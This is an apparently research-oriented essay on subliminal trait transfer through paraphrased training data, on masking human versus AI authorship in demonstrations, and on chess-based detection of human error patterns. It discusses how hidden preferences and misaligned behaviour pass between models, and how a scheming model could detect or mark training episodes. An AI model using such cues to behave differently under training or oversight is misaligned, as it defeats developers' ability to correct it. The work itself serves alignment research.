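1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,000 sentences that didn't mention animals, for example about how microscopes magnify things.
2. GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, paraphrased each sentence about 15 times. Its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) told it that it loved dolphins and thought about them all the time. The request itself told it to preserve the meaning exactly.
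3. Another model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded everything at or below 0.95. They also discarded any paraphrase containing words such as "ocean", "swim" or "fin".
4. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. It never saw the teacher's system prompt.

Gisler and colleagues trained a control student on paraphrases that GPT-4.1 nano had written without a system prompt. They asked this control and the student of a dolphin-loving teacher for their favourite animal in 50 different ways, 200 times each. The dolphin-lover's student named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 3.6 for owls, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves when the teacher loved those animals instead, though the owl result could have been due to chance.

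The filters seem to have worked as intended. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted, mostly for clumsy wording. The word "wave" appeared five times in the dolphin teacher's paraphrases and once in the control's, but in contexts such as sound waves. Other differences had no obvious connection with the animal. For example, the eagle teacher used "countless" 24 times and the control once. A classifier based only on this word would improve on chance by about a tenth of a percentage point.

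Gisler and colleagues also had the teachers paraphrase sentences attacking their favourite animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The student's preference for dolphins was still 18.1 percentage points higher than the control's (52.5% against 34.4%), and its preference for eagles was 12.8 points higher. The teacher occasionally softened an insult, turning "brutal predators" into "fierce hunters", but the second judge found only seven softened or reversed paraphrases for dolphins, about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases checked.

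The hostile sentences were a weak test of whether content can block a trait, because they didn't seem to make the control student like dolphins less either. Even so, the experiment shows a limit of the fidelity checks developers might use on rewritten demonstrations. Such a check can find a missing "perhaps", but these paraphrases passed it and still changed the student.

In an earlier experiment with a more worrying trait, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained to give harmful answers paraphrased ordinary ones. Researchers removed the paraphrases that a judge model flagged as misaligned and trained a normal copy of Llama on the rest. The copy's share of misaligned answers to a set of test questions rose from 0.32% to 5.5%. This is weaker evidence of a hidden signal, because the paraphrases included openly bad advice before filtering and the judge may have missed some of it.

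### How a preference gets into unrelated words

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked inside the models. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Blank and colleagues recorded a model's activations under a system prompt about loving cats and under a neutral one, and took the average difference:

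v_teacher = average of [h(cat prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Here h stands for the activations and x for requests unrelated to cats. Adding such a vector to a model's activations can change its behaviour without any prompt, so researchers call it a steering vector. For the student, they took the average change that training had produced:

v_student = average of [h after training(x) − h before training(x)]

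As training went on, v_student became more closely aligned with v_teacher. When Blank and colleagues removed v_teacher while the teacher was writing its numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student, although the cat prompt was still in place. When they added v_teacher to a teacher without the prompt, the student acquired the preference. Reversing the student's own change along v_student removed more than half of its new behaviour. The vector therefore explains much of the effect, though they don't claim that it explains all of it.

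On their account, the vector makes the teacher favour cats, but it also slightly shifts many unrelated choices. Filtering removes the references to cats but leaves the other shifts. A student that learns to reproduce those shifts moves towards the same vector, and so also comes to favour cats. This would also explain the result with hostile sentences, since the vector influenced the teacher's word choice whatever the sentence was about. Using a preference for tigers in Llama 3.1 8B, Blank and colleagues confirmed that a single vector carried most of the effect in paraphrased text too.

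Some traits did not transfer. For four of 16 animals, including raccoons and frogs, neither adding the vector nor training on the teacher's numbers ever made the model name the animal. But whole personas could transfer. One student trained on numbers from a teacher told to be a pirate introduced itself as "Captain Jack".

The instructions given to a rewriting model could therefore affect the trained model in ways that no single answer shows. Suppose a bicycle shop's assistant rewrites the mechanic's advice under a system prompt that tells it to favour the shop's repair service. It might render "Measure 12 links" faithfully every time and still make the model trained on its rewrites more likely to recommend the shop. Nobody has tested this case, but a plain system prompt would be an easy precaution.

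### Whether the two models must be related

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different base models, and they proved a theorem that helps to explain why. A simplified version is short. Let θ₀ be the weights (adjustable numbers) that teacher and student both start from, and let the teacher's training add a small change Δ. On any text, the teacher's output then shifts by about JΔ, where J is a matrix recording how much each output depends on each weight. The student starts at θ₀ and takes a small training step, of size η, to bring its output closer to the teacher's. That step is

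s = η JᵀJΔ

and its overlap with the teacher's own change is

Δ · s = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any text, even number sequences, never moves the student in the opposite direction to Δ and usually moves it at least slightly along Δ. The argument holds only if the student and teacher start from the same weights, a requirement that Anthropic's summary of the research also notes.

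An effect may still occur where no one has proved that it does. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models related in different ways. They counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. The last column gives the median gain among only the students that exceeded every control, and "starting weights" means the random weights before any training.

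| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

All five rates were far above chance, so a shared base model isn't necessary for the effect, but it makes the effect much stronger. When the models differed, the largest gains often came after so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

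Tang and colleagues also tried training the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Students trained this way gained no consistent advantage from being the same model as the teacher. A rewriting model supplies only finished text, so the results in the table are more relevant to masking.

Skills can transfer too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, had it answer everyday instructions, and trained a student from the same model on those answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points. When training updated only some components of both models, it rose by 32.5 points, to 59.8%. A student from a different family, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after training on the skilled teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on an ordinary teacher's. A rewriting model related to the student might therefore add its own pattern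 of skills to the mechanic's.

Some studies report stronger transfer between unrelated models when the teacher writes free answers instead of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up work found subtle traces of the teacher's preference in those answers, which people and judge models could often spot. That would be ordinary leakage of content, and a strict paraphrase leaves less room for it. The Llama experiment with harmful answers found only small effects between Llama and Qwen, and Gisler and colleagues didn't test transfer between different models.

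Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank adaptation, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. Feng and colleagues showed that this result depended partly on the amount of data. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student model with the smallest possible addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. With 500,000 sequences, the preference transferred strongly under both methods.

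Penalties for moving far from the original weights also strengthened the effect in many of their tests, which is inconvenient because developers use these penalties to stop a model from forgetting what it knows. Developers also can't certify a batch of rewritten demonstrations as harmless after testing one training method, because a different method might bring out a trait that the first one didn't. Feng and colleagues recommend testing for such traits with everyday requests as well as direct questions. Many of their student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in reply to unrelated requests.

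### Models that write like other models

A rewriting model can also leave a mark that the trained model already learned to recognize in earlier training. In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, Ziqian Zhong took 1,000 everyday questions from *No Robots*, collected answers from several models and removed any that named a model or a company. The open model OLMo-3 32B claimed to be Claude in 52.8% of its replies to questions about its identity after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 2.8% after training on the human answers.

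OLMo and Claude have different base models, so the theorem doesn't apply. Zhong suggests that OLMo had already been trained on a lot of text by and about AI models, and had learned that writers with a certain style call themselves Claude. Older teachers generally had more effect than newer ones, which fits this explanation because the web contains more of their writing.

A drastic change of style can mask the original author for some models but not all. Zhong had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite Claude's answers in caveman speech to separate style from substance. A list of places in Brazil became "Brazil have many cities." The rewriting removed nearly all of the increase in claims to be Claude in two of the three models tested. In DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the 66 percentage points remained, perhaps because the model also responded to what Claude tends to say.

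In a follow-up experiment, the researchers tested what happens when one model imitates another. Three teacher models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each wrote 1,000 answers in the style of each of the other two. In one version the researchers named the model to imitate, and in the other they showed three anonymous examples of its answers. They then trained three student models on each set of answers, for 36 training runs in all.

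Two classifiers, trained on the teachers' normal answers, judged which of the three had written a text. The better one was right 82.1% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Its results show how far the imitation went:

| What changed | Average shift towards the imitated model |
|---|---|
| Teacher's writing, model named | 6.2 points |
| Teacher's writing, three examples | 21.2 points |
| Student's writing after training, both versions | 10.6 points |
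| Student's claims to be the imitated model, both versions | 0.3 points |

The 0.3-point difference could easily be due to chance. Although the style had partly shifted to that of the rewriting model, students still claimed to be the model that originally wrote their training data, at a rate 17.7 points above students trained on human answers.

One explanation is that the real writer leaves a fainter mark that imitation doesn't remove and these classifiers don't measure, though the researchers don't claim to have found it. A simpler one is that the imitation was poor. In 35 of the 36 runs, the classifier still scored the real writer as the closest match for the student's writing, so the students may have named the model they still sounded most like. But students whose style moved further weren't more likely to change their claims. In the most successful imitation, Gemini writing like GPT,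 the students' writing moved by 30.5 points on average across three repetitions, yet their claims to be GPT fell slightly. DeepSeek was again a partial exception, because it shifted towards claiming to be Claude when Gemini imitated Claude.

Both experiments were small. Zhong trained each model once, the follow-up trained most of its models once, and both used the same 22 identity questions. A model that claims to be Claude also may not behave like Claude or share its opinions. Zhong trained a large Qwen model on Claude's answers until it claimed to be Claude 40.3% of the time, then asked it about politically sensitive topics in China. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five answers on the subject, while Claude hedged every time.

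For masking, the style results matter more than the claims. If developers ask one model to rewrite the mechanic's advice in the trained model's style, a classifier may well still recognise the rewriting model. The more encouraging results from the tests with inserted text came when Claude imitated its own style.

### From model-written text to human demonstrations

None of these experiments measured how much information about a human writer remains after a model rewrites their demonstration. In the dolphin study, one model wrote the original sentences, and the model that rewrote them was the one with the love of dolphins. The result shows that a rewriting model's traits can enter the data, but not that the original author's traits survive.

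The proposed mechanism gives some reason to expect that a person's hidden preferences would not transfer this way. The theorem requires shared weights, and the steering vector works best within one model. The mechanic shares neither weights nor activations with the trained model. If the mechanic loves dolphins, nothing in these studies suggests that training on "12 inches dead" would pass that preference to the model. People can still leave traits in the content, for example by using a ruler where a model would suggest a wear gauge, and a faithful paraphrase would keep the ruler.

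Zhong's caveman test comes closest to measuring whether the first author's style remains detectable after rewriting, because Claude wrote the answers and a different model rewrote them. But the students already knew Claude's style and could link it to a name. A mechanic's style has no such name, so a model could detect that the advice came from a human without revealing this when asked about its identity.

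The effect may also be weaker in ordinary rewriting. Gisler and colleagues told their teacher model to fill its answers with love for an animal, and trained the student on the paraphrases ten times over. A normal rewriting model gets no such instruction, and its tendencies may be weaker or may already be present in the trained model. The control student's favourite animals hardly changed after it trained on ordinary paraphrases written by a copy of itself.

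### Choosing the rewriting model

That control result supports letting the model being trained rewrite the demonstrations itself. It adds no unfamiliar traits, and its style is the one the demonstrations are supposed to match. But imitation training is meant to replace the habits of a model that developers don't trust, and here that same model would write every word of the demonstrations. In the follow-up to Zhong's experiment, training on human answers strongly reduced how often DeepSeek and GPT-OSS claimed their usual identity, while training on answers by AI models reduced it less. If other traits behave similarly, rewriting could preserve the habits that the human demonstrations were supposed to replace. A scheming model would also have a reason to mark the rewritten text so that it could later recognise training.

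A relative of the trained model, such as an earlier version, avoids some of this if developers have better reasons to trust it. But subliminal learning is strongest between models with the same base and different dispositions, as these two would be. The developers would need to test the relative itself for unwanted traits, since inspecting its paraphrases could miss them. Gisler and colleagues similarly suggest evaluating the model that generates the data and recording which model wrote what.

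An unrelated model is the safest choice for avoiding hidden traits, but Claude's reaction to passages reworded by other models suggests that it is the worst choice for style. Style can reveal that an episode is training even without any sign that a person was involved. If every training episode sounds like Gemini and the trained model's own answers don't, sounding like Gemini indicates training just as reliably as the misspelling "casette" did.

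Developers could spread the work over several rewriting models. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced subliminal learning to a small share of tokens, roughly 5–18%, where teachers with different biases would have continued the text differently. Mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the transfer of biases. Mixing would help less with masking, because the data would still be written in foreign styles.

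The rewriting model's foreign style stops being a cue only if that model also rewrites the trained model's own answers. Rewriting finished answers would be too late for the safety argument, because the trained model would already have written each one as a continuation of its own unaltered words. The rewriting model would have to rewrite each answer piece by piece as it is written, in both training and use, so that the trained model always continues from rewritten text.

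## A study that put human and AI research ideas into one style

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, tested whether an AI could propose research as well as an expert can. They had one language model rewrite both the human and the AI proposals in the same style so that reviewers would judge the ideas and not the prose. They trained no model on the rewritten proposals, but masking demonstrators' styles with a neutral one would need the same step, and they published their full prompt for it.

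### One prompt for every proposal

Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing each wrote one proposal, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote as many proposals on each topic as they did. Then 79 researchers, including some of the original 49, reviewed the proposals without knowing which ones the agent had written.

Some of the masking happened before any rewriting, because people and AI received the same instructions, worked example and template, which ran from a title and problem statement to a fallback plan. The rewriting model then edited each proposal to match the template's style. It could change wording, punctuation and layout, replace informal phrases and remove numbered citations, but it was instructed not to rename a method, drop an example or leave out a dataset. The one exception for content was that it updated any mention of Claude or Llama to the latest version,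 so that an outdated model name would not hint at who had written the proposal.

The first author then read every human proposal to check that nothing was missing. The proposals were about 900 words each, or some 44,000 words in total. One person can read that much, but not the ten million answers that people write in Greenblatt and Roger's example.

Experts told the rewritten human and AI ideas apart correctly 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Si and colleagues call this test small-scale but don't give its size, so the figure is hard to interpret. If the test had 20 guesses, someone who is normally right 70% of the time would still score 50% or less about 5% of the time. People are also fairly weak classifiers, so the experts may have missed differences that remained.

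### Marks that survived the rewriting

The paper prints eight proposals in full and reveals who wrote them. The four AI titles begin "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", "Linguistic Pivot Constellation", "Semantic Divergence Minimization" and "Temporal Dependency Unfolding", each followed by a colon and an explanation. Three of the human titles are plain descriptions, such as "Modular Calibration for Long-form Answers", and the fourth begins "Autoprompting:". All eight can be classified correctly by checking for an invented name of three or more words before a colon. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the answers, and eight titles are very few. But the prompt forbade renaming methods, so it preserved this kind of stylistic marker.

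Length is another candidate, since the human proposals averaged 902 words and the AI proposals 1,186. If both lengths are roughly normally distributed, a classifier that only counts words would be right about 72% of the time. The paper doesn't say whether the proposals were counted before or after the rewriting, but the rewriting model was not allowed to add or remove details, so it could have done little to close the gap.

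The reviewers' scores and comments also differed by source, in ways that no change of wording would remove. The AI's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Guessing "AI" whenever a single reviewer gave an above-average novelty score would be right about 59% of the time. In their comments, reviewers often found the AI's ideas vague about how to carry them out, while the human ideas stayed closer to familiar problems and datasets.

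### What later studies found under the common style

One difference between the AI and human ideas appeared only when people tried them out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out proposals from the first study, which took an average of 103 hours each. New reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing the source. The AI ideas' effectiveness score fell 1.88 points from what reviewers had predicted, and the human ideas' score fell only 0.05. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind. With 43 projects, that final gap could be due to chance, but the difference between the two drops was too large to be.

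The first reviewers had the full proposals and still missed these weaknesses. A model that understands the subject better than them might notice the weaknesses and could then use them as a clue to who wrote the proposal.

Classifiers also do much better than the 50% suggests. Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, took 846 computer science papers from before ChatGPT and had language models propose their own solutions to the same problems. For each pair, the same model condensed the human and the AI idea into three paragraphs, and further rounds of rewriting followed. The best classifier's F1 score, which is close to its balanced accuracy here, fell with each round:

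| Rounds of shared rewriting | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.3% |
| 2 | 83.4% |
| 3 | 70.9% |
| 4 | 65.1% |
| 5 | 63.2% |

Words such as "adaptive" and "hybrid" helped the classifiers identify the AI's ideas. Part of the early gap probably comes from comparing human ideas taken from finished papers with AI ideas that were only plans, rather than from authorship. The 63% figure may be too low, since the classifiers were small and a stronger one might find more. Rewriting for a general audience hid the source best, and Shahriar and colleagues think this is because it leaves out technical detail. Rewriting an expert's demonstration this way would remove the same detail.

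Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the content of ideas rather than their wording. They reduced each of 11,683 published papers to a motivation and a method, then asked nine models for new ideas in the same format, based on earlier work related to each paper. Another model sorted every motivation into one of seven types. "Bridge" ideas, which aim to connect separate lines of work, made up 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1–64.2% of the models' ideas.

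The total variation distance between the human and AI labels ranged from 0.35 to 0.52, depending on the model, so someone who knew only this label could identify the source with 67–76% accuracy. Letting the models reason first increased the distance, from 0.38 to 0.59 for Qwen3-8B. Only the human ideas went through an extraction step, with a prompt to identify what was new compared with earlier work. That may have made bridges look rarer among the human ideas than they were.

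### Why both sources should go through the same model

The extraction step in that study is a form of one-way matching, since it changed the human side and left the AI's alone. Rewriting both sides comes with a guarantee that one-way matching lacks. Let H stand for the human texts, A for the AI's texts and M for the rewriting model. Then

d(M(H), M(A)) ≤ d(H, A)

so shared rewriting can never make the two sources easier to tell apart. The proof is short:

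1. The best classifier for the rewritten texts has a balanced accuracy of ½ + ½ d(M(H), M(A)).
2. Anyone who has the original texts can run M on them and pass the results to that classifier, which will be right just as often.
3. No method can exceed ½ + ½ d(H, A) on the originals.
4. The first figure therefore can't be larger than the second.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, give a more general version that also covers other measures of distance. The guarantee requires M to treat both sources alike, with the same prompt and no label identifying a text's source. It also applies to the trained model, however well that model can recognize its own habits, as long as it receives only rewritten text. If it keeps its original draft, it has more information for telling the sources apart.

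Shared rewriting can't strengthen the most extreme clues either. Greenblatt and Roger's argument depends on R, which is how many times more likely a text is to come from the model than from a person. A rewritten text's R is a weighted average of the R values of all the originals that could have produced it, so rewriting can't raise the highest R. For example, if rewriting turns clumsy and ordinary answers into the same sentence, the clumsy ones no longer stand out.

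None of this holds when only the human side changes. Suppose every answer about a worn chain is either blunt ("bin it") or polite ("consider replacing it"). People are blunt 60% of the time and the AI 40%, so d is 0.20. The rewriting model makes some of people's blunt answers polite and leaves their polite ones unchanged.

| Blunt answers made polite | Blunt in M(H) | Blunt in M(A) | Only human side rewritten: d(M(H), A) | Both rewritten: d(M(H), M(A)) |
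|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One third | 40% | 27% | 0 | 0.13 |
| Nine tenths | 6% | 4% | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| All | 0% | 0% | 0.40 | 0 |

One-way matching is perfect in the second row because the rewriting model happens to soften exactly the right share. If it softens too large a share, the human answers become easier to identify than before rewriting, because they are now too polite. Real text has thousands of such features, and a rewriting model would have to get the level right for all of them at once. With shared rewriting, M can overshoot without harm because it overshoots on both sides.

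Rewriting all texts in a shared style can still improve a particular classifier's performance, because the guarantee applies only to the best possible classifier. In *Decoupling Content and Expression*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025) tried to detect whether an AI had supplied a text's content, regardless of who had worded it. Their detector, which measures how predictable the words are, had an AUROC of 0.711 on the original texts. This rose to 0.798 after a language model simplified every text, apparently because simplification removed distracting differences in wording. Combining the original and simplified versions gave 0.855. Developers who test masking with a single weak detector could therefore see its score rise even though the texts had become no easier to tell apart.

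### A rewriting model trained to defeat a classifier

A fixed prompt removes only the stylistic marks its author thought of. The commenter under *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning* suggested having the rewriting model find such marks itself by competing with a classifier, as in a generative adversarial network. The model would rewrite both human and AI texts, varying the phrasing somewhat at random, and learn to prevent the classifier from identifying the source. A second score would penalise the model for changing the meaning.

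One way to write M's goal is as a quantity to minimise:

(accuracy of the best classifier on M(H) and M(A)) + λ × (loss of meaning)

where λ sets how much the meaning counts. Such a model might discover the invented names before a colon without anyone pointing them out. The commenter was mainly thinking of quirks in human writing that a model can recognise but has trouble producing, which M could learn to remove.

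According to the comment, when the trained model works alone, M's version would also occasionally replace the text the model had written so far. The model would then be used to continuing words it hadn't chosen, so it could no longer infer from surprising words that a person was involved.

This resembles Christiano's game, with M replacing Hugh, the cooperative human who adapts to the judge. But Hugh could refuse a change he considered harmful, whereas M's only check on a change is its meaning score. Nobody seems to have tested the proposal on demonstrations.

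### The trained model's own words

The guarantee compares M(H) with M(A), but the trained model's raw output is still A. If every demonstration has gone through M and the developers replace the model's text only occasionally, a long stretch of raw output will indicate that the model is in use. The relevant distance is then d(M(H), A), which can grow, unlike d(M(H), M(A)).

Piece-by-piece rewriting during use would avoid this, because the trained model would never see more than one piece of its own raw text. However, it requires a second model to run throughout use, and users receive M's version. A rewriting model that turns "may" into "is" would therefore introduce errors into every answer as well as the training data.

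A less demanding option is to rely on the trained model to pick up the neutral style from its demonstrations. It probably would to a large extent, since fine-tuning passes on style easily. But the model would still be imitating, with the same kind of small errors that caused the original problem. In the example with nine tenths of the blunt answers softened, the demonstrations are blunt 6% of the time, and the trained model might be blunt 9% of the time. That gap is tiny, but a long answer contains many such gaps. M would also need further training, because it learned to defeat a classifier trained on the model's old style.

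### Content that reveals its author

Adversarial training has a more basic limitation. If people and models tend to say different things, M can hide the source completely only by obscuring what they said. Zhao and Gordon proved a version of this for programs that make predictions about people while hiding a trait such as race or gender.

Their argument applies directly to the bridge ideas. Suppose that M has made human and AI ideas impossible to tell apart, and a reader tries to say which of the originals were bridges. The reader must answer "bridge" equally often for both sources, say in a share p of cases, because the rewritten texts are distributed identically. But the true shares are 12.1% for people and 47.1% for the models closest to them. The reader's error rates on the two sources therefore add up to at least

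|p − 0.121| + |0.471 − p| ≥ 0.35

whatever p is. If the masking is imperfect and leaves a distance d between the rewritten sources, the minimum falls to 0.35 − d. Keeping the bridges fully recognisable thus requires a distance of at least 0.35, which lets a classifier reach about 67% accuracy.

The mechanic's refusal to let someone ride a clicking bicycle is an example of how this could affect a demonstration. The sentence "I can't tell which from here" is a good clue that a person is writing. M could defeat the classifier by deleting it, but that would also remove the reason not to ride. M could also add the sentence to the AI's answers, including those where the cause was obvious, but then the rider could no longer learn anything from the doubt.

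The meaning score is supposed to prevent both, but common similarity measures barely change when a doubt is deleted. The classifier would reward M for every such deletion that made the source harder to guess. Si and colleagues forbade any change of content, had an expert check the result, and accepted that the invented names would stay. Developers who use an adversarial rewriting model would face the same choice when they set λ. A high value preserves what the mechanic knew but leaves some clues to the author. Lowering it removes more of those clues but makes M more likely to delete the warning.

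## Chess as a test of human errors, knowledge and timing

Rewording can't hide what a demonstrator knows, gets wrong or thinks about for a long time. Chess lets researchers study these signatures separately from writing style, because a move has no spelling or phrasing. Chess also has billions of recorded human games, many with the time each player took, and programs strong enough to grade every move.

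### Grading moves and catching cheats

A chess engine such as Stockfish searches possible continuations and scores each position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move's centipawn loss is how much worse it leaves the player than the engine's best move would have. If the best move keeps an advantage of 50 and the player's move leads to a disadvantage of 100, the loss is 150. The same loss matters less in a game that is already decided, so researchers often convert scores into chances of winning. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) defines a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points.

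Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, uses chess engine scores to look for players who secretly consult a program. Good players often find the engine's top move unaided, so he estimates how often someone of their rating would find it in the same positions. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) gives an expected match rate of 39% for a rating of 1400 and 61% for 2800, the level of a world champion.

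The model behind his full test comes from Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*:

1. An engine scores the available moves. Let δᵢ be how much worse move i is than the best one, in pawns, with differences counting for less when one side is far ahead.
2. Each move gets a weight yᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ/s)ᶜ). A player with a smaller s (sensitivity) notices smaller differences, and c (consistency) reflects how reliably they avoid moves they recognise as worse.
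3. The best move has probability p₀ and every other move has pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), with p₀ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

They fitted s and c to games between players of each rating. If s is 0.1, c is 0.5, and the best move has two alternatives with δ of 0.1 and 0.4, the model gives the three moves probabilities of about 65%, 31% and 4%. For a more discerning player with an s of 0.07, the probability of the best move rises to 69%.

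To judge a set of games, Regan adds up these predictions. Let rᵢ be the predicted probability that the player chooses the engine's favourite in position i, and let mᵢ be 1 if they did and 0 if not. The z-score is

z = (Σmᵢ − Σrᵢ) / √Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ)

If the model gives a player a 50% chance of matching the engine on each of 100 moves, and the player matches it on 70, the z-score is (70 − 50)/5 = 4. According to *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, about one honest performance in 31,574 would score this high.

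The probability that a player with a z-score of 4 is guilty depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in person, and about one in 50 online. Even if every cheater reached that score, the probability of guilt would be only 76% in person, at a rate of one in 10,000, compared with 99.8% online.

When Regan runs the full test on someone whose rough screening score looked suspicious, he most often finds that their positions had unusually obvious best moves. Comparisons between human and model demonstrations could mislead in the same way if the people happened to get easier tasks, which would make them look more skilled than they are.

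### Why random mistakes don't look human

A simple way to make a strong chess program play like an amateur is to weaken it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They limited how far ahead the chess program Stockfish could look, then measured how often each version chose the move a person had played in each of nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900.

The Stockfish versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and a strong version was usually the best predictor of even fairly weak players. Weakening the engine made it lose more often, but it didn't lose the way amateurs do. Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, matched 46% of moves at its strongest. Earlier, weaker copies of Leela matched fewer moves and didn't resemble players of any particular level either.

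People tend to make mistakes in particular kinds of position, while random errors can occur anywhere. In an invented example with 80 easy positions and 20 hard ones, a person solves 90% of the easy positions and 40% of the hard ones. A perfect program is altered to make a mistake 20% of the time, whatever the position. Both solve about 80 of the 100 positions, but the person makes mistakes more often in the hard ones.

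| Player | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Hard, right | Hard, wrong | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 80 |
| Program with random errors | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80 |

A classifier given only whether a move was right can do no better than chance. If it is also given how hard the position was, the total variation distance is 0.16, so it can be right 58% of the time after a single move. A mistake in a hard position is three times as likely to come from the person as from the program, while a mistake in an easy position is twice as likely to come from the program.

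If the moves are independent, these small clues combine so that a sequence of 40 moves by the program is typically about 60 times as likely to be played by the program as by the person. In Greenblatt and Roger's setting, where people do 1% of the tasks, seeing such a sequence would lower the probability of training from 1% to about 0.02%.

Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, simulated a cheat who exploits this weakness of averages. They generated honest games about as accurate as those of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, then rearranged the quality of the moves so that the best ones fell in the hardest positions. The average centipawn loss stayed at 4.27, the match rate at 47.2% and Regan's z-score at −1.05. The z-score therefore had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. A test that tracked how move quality varied with difficulty reached an AUROC of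 about 0.75 on single games.

In a further simulation, a cheat took a little help on every move. The averages detected this perfectly, but the new test barely detected it, with an AUROC of 0.59. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave an AUROC of at least 0.94 for both cheats. These figures could be too high, because real cheating may not follow Turk and Polson's simulated patterns. But the averages are equal as a matter of arithmetic, and the same would hold for demonstrations. Developers who check only that people and the model have the same average score could miss a large difference in where each makes errors.

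### Programs that copy human mistakes

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's program, Maia, learns from human games instead of self-play. They trained nine versions, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each to predict the next human move, whether or not it was good. The versions predicted between 46% and 53% of moves correctly, and each did best on players near its own level. Letting Maia look ahead before choosing a move lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

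All these programs predict good moves better than bad ones. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a single model covering every rating, suggests this is because people try to avoid mistakes, so the mistakes they make are more random. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest version, Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of moves on a test set where Maia-2 matched 52.0%.

A perfect imitator would match well under 100% of human moves, because people of the same rating often choose different moves. Move-matching can also favour the more recognisable of two programs. Suppose that 60% of people recapture a piece in some position and 40% blunder. A program that always recaptures matches people 60% of the time, although it never blunders and the distance between its distribution of moves and theirs is 0.4. A program that recaptures 60% of the time and blunders 40% of the time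 matches them only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), yet nobody could distinguish its choices from theirs. Masking depends on the whole distribution of moves, which is also why Greenblatt and Roger assume sampling at temperature 1.

Chess players can be identified by which mistakes they make, but hardly at all by the size of those mistakes. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes a separate version of Maia for each of 400 players, trained on that player's games. Given 100 new games by one of them, researchers could identify the player 98.3% of the time by checking which version best predicted the moves. Using only the blunders, they were right 98.9% of the time. A classifier that used only the size of each error was right at most 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing.

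This method needs thousands of past games from every candidate, but later methods need far fewer. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained one model to summarise anyone's style from 100 games. It picked the right player out of 2,844 candidates 86% of the time without seeing the opening moves, and 98% of the time with them. It did much worse on top players, identifying 31% of them among 2,157 candidates. *Matilda* (2026) describes a newer system, Maia4All, that can start predicting an individual's moves from about 20 games.

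McIlroy-Young and colleagues also split one player's games by whether the player had opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, and found that the two sets looked as different as games by two separate people. Switching openings would help to hide who was playing, but the moves could still be recognisably human.

Individual patterns of error create a further problem for an imitator. One person's mistakes are related, so a program that draws each mistake from the whole population may combine errors that no single person would make together. A model that copied 40 people like the mechanic in the bicycle example might give the exact wear limit for a chain and then not know what a cassette is. That combination would look odd, even if a person could plausibly have each gap in its knowledge.

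### Thinking time

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program that also copies how people use their time. The team trained it on 91 million blitz games, in which each side usually has three to five minutes in total. At every turn, Allie predicts the next move, how many seconds a person would think about it, and who will win. It treats resigning as a possible move.

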